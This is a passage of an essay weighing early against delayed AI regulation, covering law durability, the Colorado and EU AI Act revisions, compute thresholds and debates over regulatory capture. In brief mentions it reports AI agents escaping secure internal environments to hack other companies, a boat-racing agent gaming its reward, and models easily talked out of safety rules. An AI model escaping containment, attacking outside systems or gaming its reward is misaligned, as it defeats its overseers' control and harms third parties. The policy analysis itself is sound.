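Lawmakers amend laws far more often than they repeal them outright, and the evidence on which laws last is a problem for the case for waiting. Maltzman and Shipan find that laws last longest when one party controls the government, when the two chambers of Congress are ideologically close, and when the law is simple and uncontroversial. *The roots of legislative durability*, a thesis on federal law from 1789 to 2012, finds that the most durable provisions are those that Congress debated at length, after gaining experience in the field, and did not pass in the last moments of a session. Critics of early regulation most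 fear a complicated law that legislators pass in a hurry, before they understand the subject. This evidence suggests that such a law is less durable than most. Critics can reply that frequent amendment doesn't necessarily improve a law, since legislators may keep adjusting the details of one whose basic idea is wrong.

These figures don't measure how much difference passing a law made, since a popular law might have passed a few years later anyway. Close referendums in American states allow a fairer test, because the measures that barely won and those that barely lost probably had similar support. Among such votes since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force a century later. Just under 40% of those that failed were also in force by then, because states had adopted them after the vote. Narrowly winning therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force a century later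 by about 40 percentage points. The most likely reason is that people stop paying attention after the campaign, so the policy stays as it is whether or not voters would choose it today.

This is some of the best evidence for stickiness, but it applies equally to proposals that fail to pass. A safety rule that narrowly loses today may not come back for decades, even if the danger becomes clearer, so a legislature that votes one down may be less able to act later than it expects. Persistence was weaker for measures that attracted a lot of news coverage, as AI does.

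### The record of AI rules

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. This also ended frontier developers' duty under the order to report to the federal government. Much like Lewis's agencies, the AI Safety Institute survived. The Commerce Department had set it up alongside the order, and it was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

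Reversal took longer in Colorado, even though the governor wanted changes from the start. When Jared Polis signed the AI Act in May 2024, he complained of its "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a group to revise it. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy organization EPIC, attempts to amend the act failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that year. In the special session, the legislature only moved the starting date from February to June 2026.

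In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general then agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court paused enforcement until two weeks after its ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The lawsuit thus suspended the act before the legislature had agreed on a replacement. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the act was due to take effect, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law.

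The 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Companies using such systems would also have had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' effects. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops those duties. Instead, companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about things such as their job, loan or medical care. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it, and they can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable.

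EPIC sees the change as a loss of important safety and testing requirements. Goodwin calls it "more than a regulatory rollback", because the new law covers banks and credit unions that the old one exempted and prevents companies from shifting liability for discrimination onto one another by contract. Goodwin also expects some companies to keep doing the assessments that are no longer required, to protect themselves in court. On either reading, Colorado removed the duties that companies most disliked but still has a law in place.

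Pressure from industry, the federal government and the governor was enough to bring about this reversal, although it took two years. Democrats controlled Colorado's government throughout, so a change of party does not explain it.

The EU amended its AI Act at a similar age, through a more demanding procedure. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The package also made the act stricter by banning "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*,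 December 2026). The amendments took eight months to pass, which is quick for an EU regulation and suggests that the number of formal steps matters less when the institutions agree and a deadline is close.

### Young rules and settled ones

All three AI rules were less than two years old when governments changed them. The Colorado act and the EU's high-risk duties had not yet applied, so no company had spent a year complying with them and nobody had used the rights they created. The factors that usually make a rule hard to change had hardly begun to develop. These cases show that an AI rule can be changed soon after it passes, but they are poor evidence about a rule that has been in force for ten years.

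A late starting date may have made the rules fragile. Scheffler uses the term "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" for the tension between getting a law passed and making it last, and a long delay before a law applies is a plausible example. The delay reassures companies while the bill is under debate, then gives them time to campaign against the law before anyone depends on it. Colorado and the EU allowed such a delay. Illinois has too, and its audit requirement will be open to the same kind of campaign throughout 2027.

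The parts of the EU act that already applied fared better. The Omnibus added to the act's bans on certain uses of AI, which had been in force since February 2025. We would expect this if rules become harder to remove once they apply, but the bans were also cheaper to obey than the high-risk duties and probably more popular.

The three rules were also unusually prominent. Technology companies and the White House were both campaigning against Colorado's act, and few laws attract such opponents. If policies mostly persist because people forget about them, obscure AI rules are the most likely to outlast the reasons for them. Examples include a numerical threshold or a filing requirement that costs each company too little to fight over. A sunset clause would therefore be most useful in a rule that nobody is likely to campaign against.

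### Easy repeal and good rules

The historical figures measure the chance that lawmakers drop a rule for any reason, whereas r covers only needless rules. The reasons often have little to do with whether the rule works. LegBranch finds that party strength affects repeal more than any other factor in its statistical model. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. A high repeal rate is therefore weak evidence that governments correct their mistakes, because a useful rule may be as likely to be repealed as a useless one.

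Reversals of AI rules have the same weakness. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, so his administration had no time to study whether the developers' reports had been useful. Colorado repealed its requirement for impact assessments before any company had to carry one out under the act, so the state never learned whether the assessments reduce discrimination. A rule can also lose much of its effect before it is repealed, if companies expect the repeal and put off complying.

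Whether this risk changes the decision depends on the size of the harm. In the earlier example, with a harm of 1,000 and an 80% chance of repealing a needless rule, acting was better than waiting by 15 to 14. If there were also more than about a 7% chance that lawmakers would repeal a needed rule before the harm arrived, waiting would be better, ignoring any compliance costs the repeal would save. With a harm of 10,000, that chance would have to be above 90%.

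## How a mistaken picture of the danger gets written into law

Advocates of waiting doubt that lawmakers can reliably aim AI rules well, which makes it matter more how long those rules last. In their account, lawmakers start with a risk model, a description of what could go wrong and which systems and actors would be involved. Because nobody can measure danger directly, lawmakers choose a measurable proxy that seems to go along with it and attach legal duties to that proxy. Then engineers find another way to build the technology, the proxy no longer goes along with the danger, and the duties fall on the wrong systems. In the break-even condition, this lowers e, the chance that an early rule is well aimed.

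### Misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) takes its name for this failure from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to earn them by finishing the race. Instead it drove in circles through the same bonus items, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. Similarly, a law is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that doesn't serve its purpose. It may be overinclusive, covering things its purpose gives no reason to cover, or underinclusive, leaving out things it should cover. Some error of this kind is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an order to drive safely.

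The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 missed almost everything Congress wanted it to cover. Record companies and the makers of taping equipment had argued for years over whether people could copy music at home. Congress allowed the copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders, and it wanted the recorders to block digital copies of copies. It expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote detailed rules with them in mind, but the definitions left out recordings stored on a computer's hard drive.

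The tape recorders never caught on, and people copied music with their computers instead. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover the device. The judges accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", because a manufacturer could avoid the royalty by passing the music through a computer. Congress had correctly predicted that people would make digital copies on a huge scale, but it had expected them to use tape recorders rather than computers.

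American export controls on supercomputers failed even though officials kept revising them. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the controls covered computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling faster computers than that, so the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. After three more increases in 2000 it stood at 85,000 million. But by the late 1990s anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, and no limit on a single machine could prevent that. The government kept using this measure of computing speed until 2006. Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which it no longer had any significant relation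 to its purpose.

Nevada corrected its mistake much faster. In 2011 it passed the first American law on driverless cars, but defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature soon repealed the law and wrote a narrower one. Rules that cover too much may be easier to correct than rules that cover too little, because they create opponents with money at stake. When a rule covers too little, the businesses left out have reason to resist extending it.

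These cases show how a rule can miss its target, but not how often that happens. Winter and Bullock chose them as illustrations and did not compare rules for new technologies with rules for settled ones in any depth. Another of their examples fits poorly with the case for waiting, because Congress wrote the main wording of today's federal ban on unauthorized computer access in 1996, when computers were no longer new. Read literally, that wording made it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work.

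### The two compute thresholds

Most laws on frontier AI use training computation as their proxy. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For a standard language model it takes about six operations to train each parameter on each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

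Officials settled on both figures in late 2023, when the models trained with the most computation were generally the most capable and only a few companies could afford to train them. The EU's negotiators wanted to cover models about as capable as the best then available. Executive Order 14110 used the higher figure to cover the next generation. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a smaller system might already be dangerous.

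Better algorithms have weakened the link between computation and capability. Winter and Bullock report that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because computing became cheaper. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

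Developers also began getting more from the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success, accounts for much of the difference.

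A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. That computation happens while people use the model, so it does not count towards a threshold based on training computation. A model that is harmless when it works for a few seconds might be dangerous if somebody pays to run it for a week.

### Which models fall below the line

Reinforcement learning weakens a threshold most if the law leaves it out of the count. The three main texts differ on this.

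| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Operations used in training, with no detail on the stages |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All training before deployment, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |

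California and the EU both count the later stages of training, so a company can't stay below the compute threshold just by moving work from the first stage to the second, but it can by training more efficiently. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

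Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models by California's method of counting. Many are probably above the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower and includes the computation used to produce synthetic data. But Anthropic has said, without giving figures, that many used "considerably less" than 10^26, so some may be below the EU's threshold too.

Anthropic probably remains under SB 53. A single model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models. A commenter on LessWrong thought the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26 without contradicting the statement. If they did, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework. However, it must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents only for models above that threshold.

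A threshold that leaves out some of the strongest models makes SB 53 less useful as a source of evidence, which was one of the law's main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) presents the law as an answer to the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. Companies disclose how they manage risks, the state checks what they say, and lawmakers use the results to write better rules. California took this approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But the state has no right to the same information about models the threshold leaves out, so it may be slow to find out that the threshold is wrong. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but another company might not.

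### Catching too many models or too few

Critics have predicted opposite failures for compute thresholds. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expects them to catch too many companies. In October 2026 he criticized a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The following month he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Computing gets cheaper every year, so a small company may eventually cross a fixed threshold with an ordinary model.

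Others expect dangerous models to escape regulation by falling below the law's threshold. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, writing that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below that threshold. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that outsiders could hijack these models, or talk them out of their safety rules, far more easily than with similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

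The evidence from 2026 gives more support to the fear of missing dangerous models. If some of the best Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, they were less than ten times above the EU's threshold, not a hundred. A threshold of 10^27, where Sacks places the frontier, would have missed most of the Claude models released that year. He may still be right about what happens later. Winter and Bullock expect that soon after any compute threshold takes effect, cheaper computing will push harmless models above it and better algorithms will let developers build dangerous ones below it. Raising the threshold reduces the burden on harmless models but lets more dangerous ones through.

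### The EU's changing target

The drafters of the EU AI Act had to change their picture of the technology twice before they finished. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 graded the risk of AI systems by their use. For example, software that sorted job applications or scored borrowers was high-risk, and a spam filter was not. This suited products built for one purpose, but a model that could do thousands of tasks had no obvious place in the scheme.

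OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU governments agreed on their version of the AI Act, which extended some duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build many products. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 imposed some duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

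The act came into force in August 2024. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the next month, and the later stages of training began to matter much more. The act's preamble already included fine-tuning in a model's training computation, but the Commission still had to decide who is responsible when one company retrains another's model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the second company becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This fraction is also a proxy, based on the assumption that a little extra training makes only a little difference. Reasoning models had by then given reason to doubt that assumption.

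This history supports Leicht's complaint that the technical paradigm keeps shifting while legislators try to describe it in law. If the EU had passed the 2021 text quickly, its AI law would have contained almost nothing about the models that now matter most. The slow negotiations gave legislators time to notice the omission. But the technology changed again within weeks of the act taking effect, so starting later would not have guaranteed a better description. A legislature that waited until 2025 would have known about reinforcement learning but might have missed whatever came next.

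### Models that companies keep to themselves

Lawmakers may also be mistaken about when duties should begin. Product laws usually apply once a company offers something for sale, and the EU's AI Act largely follows that pattern. Most of its duties for general-purpose models depend on the developer placing the model on the market. According to the act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes generally does not count as placed on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The assumption is that a model becomes dangerous when the public can use it.

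Events in 2026 cast doubt on that. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that this incident exposed deep flaws in government oversight of AI as well as in the companies' security. Recursive self-improvement is a further difficulty, because a company could use a model to design its successor without ever selling the original model.

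California's legislators had partly foreseen the problem. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must cover risks from internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. But the public report on a new model is due only when the company deploys it, and no outsider has to test the model before then. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that would go much further. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. These are still only recommendations, but California was planning to extend its law less than fourteen months after Newsom signed it, so a narrow first law did not stop officials from revising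 their view of the danger.

### Filters, updates and rules for companies

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that lawmakers meant them only as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. The EU act works this way. The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it. This approach handles harmless models well, particularly where the law requires little more than disclosure. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because officials first have to learn that those models deserve attention. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to add models below its threshold.

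Officials can also change some thresholds without new legislation. The Commission can amend the EU's figure unless the Parliament or the national governments object. In California, the Department of Technology will report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature could change them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027.

An agency can update a rule quickly if it has the power and wants to. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. A year later the department banned exports of the modified chips too, in a rule that took effect within a week. But the supercomputer controls show why quick updates may not be enough, since changing a threshold doesn't help once the measure itself has stopped working.

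Three years after officials chose the first compute thresholds, experts understood their faults much better but had not agreed on a replacement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace their work with common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that made o3 so much stronger than GPT-4o. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

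Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to supervise companies instead of models would avoid much of this difficulty. They suggest that a company's duties could depend on, for instance, its annual spending on AI research and development. A company that spent enough would be covered however it trained its models, and whether or not it released them.

SB 53 does this only partly, through its $500 million revenue test. Legislators raised that figure to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the combination of revenue and compute thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope. But the revenue test matters only for a company that has already crossed the compute threshold, so a very rich company that trained all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no obligations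 under the law.

A company's size is also a proxy. A revenue test misses a laboratory that keeps its models to itself and so earns nothing. A spending test would catch that laboratory but miss a small team that adapts an open-weight model, and it will miss more developers as training becomes cheaper. A spending test should still go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, since a new training method can change how much computation a model needs much faster than it changes which companies have the largest budgets. Lawmakers also have less reason to wait before writing such a rule, because they have to identify the companies most likely to build dangerous systems but don't have to predict how those systems will work.

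## Whether early rules protect the leading companies

A rule that covers only the largest companies puts the cost of compliance on them. Critics of early regulation worry about rules that also cover small companies and cost them proportionally more. This problem is distinct from regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, though critics often call it that. A rule with high fixed costs favours large companies even if none of them asked for it. Companies can also lobby for a rule that suits them, whatever it costs to obey. Exempting small firms helps with fixed costs but does little about lobbying.

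### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Much compliance work is the same for a small company as for a large one. Both have to write a safety framework, set up a reporting system and pay lawyers. A study that the European Commission ordered for its 2021 AI Act proposal estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The table compares the €330,000 figure with two hypothetical revenues.

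| Company | Annual revenue | Set-up cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €3 million | €330,000 | 11% |
| Frontier developer | €30 billion | €330,000 | 0.001% |

The start-up's burden is ten thousand times heavier. The start-up also has to pay before it knows whether anyone will buy its product. If one start-up in ten succeeds, investors pay €3.3 million in set-up costs for every success. These costs will also stop some people from starting a company, and it is hard to count how many.

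### Concentration after the EU's data protection law

The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to companies of almost every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17% on an index that sums the squares of market shares. Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

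By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The law may therefore have had little lasting effect where companies didn't expect anyone to enforce it.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that Google gained market share while most other vendors lost it. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries depended on European customers. Profits fell by about 8% at the companies exposed to the law and by nearly twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Other research links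 the law to weaker investment and to apps leaving the market.

These results show that a broad technology law can help the largest companies, at least for a while, but they don't show that fixed costs were the reason. Website owners chose which vendors to drop, and an owner worried about legal liability may prefer a well-known vendor with a large legal department. An AI law could have the same effect even if it exempted small firms. A bank that needs a language model might choose a developer with an audited safety framework over a start-up exempt from having one.

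### Companies that shape their own rules

George Stigler gave the theory of capture its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies with a lot at stake will organize, while millions of voters with a little at stake each will not. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried goods over long distances.

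Stigler described industries that wanted rules to keep competitors out, but an industry may also want no rules at all, and experts on AI policy have worried more about that. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and 9 the management of information. The study collected a small number of opinions and did not measure what companies achieved. It also predates the companies' calls for strict federal law in 2026.

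The companies' conduct fits no single theory. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU to ease the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose systems. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By late 2026 he was calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become.

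The industry is also divided. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those backing Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. If strict rules reliably protected the leading companies, it would be odd for so many of them to fund opposition to those rules. But the companies may disagree about which rules would help them, and Anthropic could gain from a law that hurts Meta.

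### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Altman agreed within hours and that the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

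In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals for Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm above the thresholds that California, New York and Illinois already use to define catastrophic risk.

Amodei set out principles for a federal law on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development as a whole. As VandeHei and Allen describe the plan, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training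 or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

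#### The case for Sacks

Sacks's complaint is strongest against the October draft, which set a low threshold of 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A start-up can raise that much, and the price will keep falling. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would cost about $140 million.

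Anthropic's draft also came about much as theorists of capture would expect. Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that his staff had gone beyond their intended task and that he had not read the result. This is a problem even if everyone acts in good faith, because legislators who lack technical staff turn to people who understand the subject, and those people bring their employer's assumptions with them.

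Anthropic also stands to gain from a slower race. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Thompson (2026) thinks in *Frontier Overhangs* that proposals for pacing may be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading developers. A company that already pays for audits and evaluators would also benefit from a law that makes its competitors pay for them.

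Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of a system of government approval. Courts are harder to capture than an approval agency. An agency deals with the same few companies for years and may come to depend on them for information and future jobs, whereas lawsuits come before many different judges and juries.

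#### The case for Amodei

A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't. Amodei therefore wants a law that binds all developers: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." If competition makes companies careless, the purpose of such a rule is to limit one form of competition, so the fact that it does so is not an objection to it.

Two details of the plan also suggest that Amodei is not seeking protection for Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. An incumbent that wanted protection from competitors and courts would ask for the opposite on both points. However, the first point is weaker evidence than it looks, because a start-up would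 find it harder than Anthropic to follow many different state laws.

The speed limit also differs from the fixed cost Sacks describes, because its burden varies by company. It most restricts the developer with the most to gain from using its newest model to build the next, and it doesn't affect a company that makes small custom models. Its effect on the leaders depends on whom it covers. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If only the leader has to wait 90 days, its lead shrinks by half. If both have to wait, the lead stays the same, and neither has to fear that the other will use the time to get ahead.

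Amodei responds to Sacks's alternative by calling for both regulation and liability. A court can award damages only after harm occurs, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability would also put some burden on start-ups, because defending a lawsuit and buying insurance are fixed costs.

#### Who has influenced whom

The plan had not become law by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes lawmakers and the White House losing patience with AI executives. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.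 If Anthropic was trying to capture Congress, it had not yet succeeded. But the stalemate also suits any company that wants no federal rules, the outcome that worried the experts in 2024.

Some of Amodei's critics share Sacks's suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds Amodei's plan too weak and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

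### Whether capture is a reason to wait

Exempting small firms addresses fixed compliance costs more directly than delaying the law does. SB 53's heaviest duties already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a start-up with €3 million would be far below that threshold. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on it. Sacks wrote in October, in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected mainly to the law's scope, which Congress could narrow without delaying the law.

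Exemptions can also discourage companies from growing. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, and an unusually large number of companies stop at 49. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated that these laws cost the country about 3.4% of GDP, given how slowly French wages adjust. A developer approaching $500 million in revenue is less likely to stop growing to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might do so to avoid a licence that takes a year to get.

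A law that exempts small developers protects competition, but its larger drawback is that it may leave dangerous models unregulated. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. Lawmakers face this tradeoff whenever they legislate, and waiting helps only if they learn in the meantime which small models are dangerous.

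Lobbying is a better reason for caution, because no exemption prevents it. Companies can capture an approval agency, and once they have, they will defend it. In the break-even condition, capture makes the rule more costly later and its repeal less likely.

But companies can also capture a law passed later, and may be better placed to do so. *MIT Technology Review* reported that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, when no comprehensive federal AI law was in force. If the leading developers keep growing, the companies that help draft a law in 2030 will be richer, and governments may depend on their products. On the other hand, another company may overtake Anthropic before Congress acts, just as Anthropic overtook OpenAI without any help from regulation. That would change which company leads, but not necessarily make the leaders as a group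 less powerful.

Incumbents' influence can change the result in the earlier example with a harm of 1,000, where acting was better than waiting by 15 to 14. If companies that benefit from the law reduce the chance of repeal from 80% to 70%, the right side rises to 18.5 and waiting is better. If there is also a 10% chance that stronger incumbents would spoil a late rule, and the later harm, H₂, is also 1,000, the left side gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, for a total of 20, and acting is better again. With an early harm of 10,000, acting is better even if incumbents make repeal impossible, by 150 to 50 before counting any risk to the late rule.

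The risk of capture is therefore a reason to wait only if companies can capture an early law more easily than a late one. That depends partly on whether governments have their own experts to check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend building that expertise, along with independent funding for research and stricter transparency rules for lobbying. A legislature could adopt these measures now, even if it puts off all other AI regulation, because none of them requires it to know which AI systems are dangerous.

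## Whether rules push development abroad

A law can fail if the work it covers moves elsewhere, even if no company influenced how it was written. Critics of early regulation argue that AI companies will move their business to places with weaker rules, so the first country to legislate will lose the industry while still being exposed to its dangers. Leakage is the share of a rule's intended effect that is lost because the activity moves.

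### What can move

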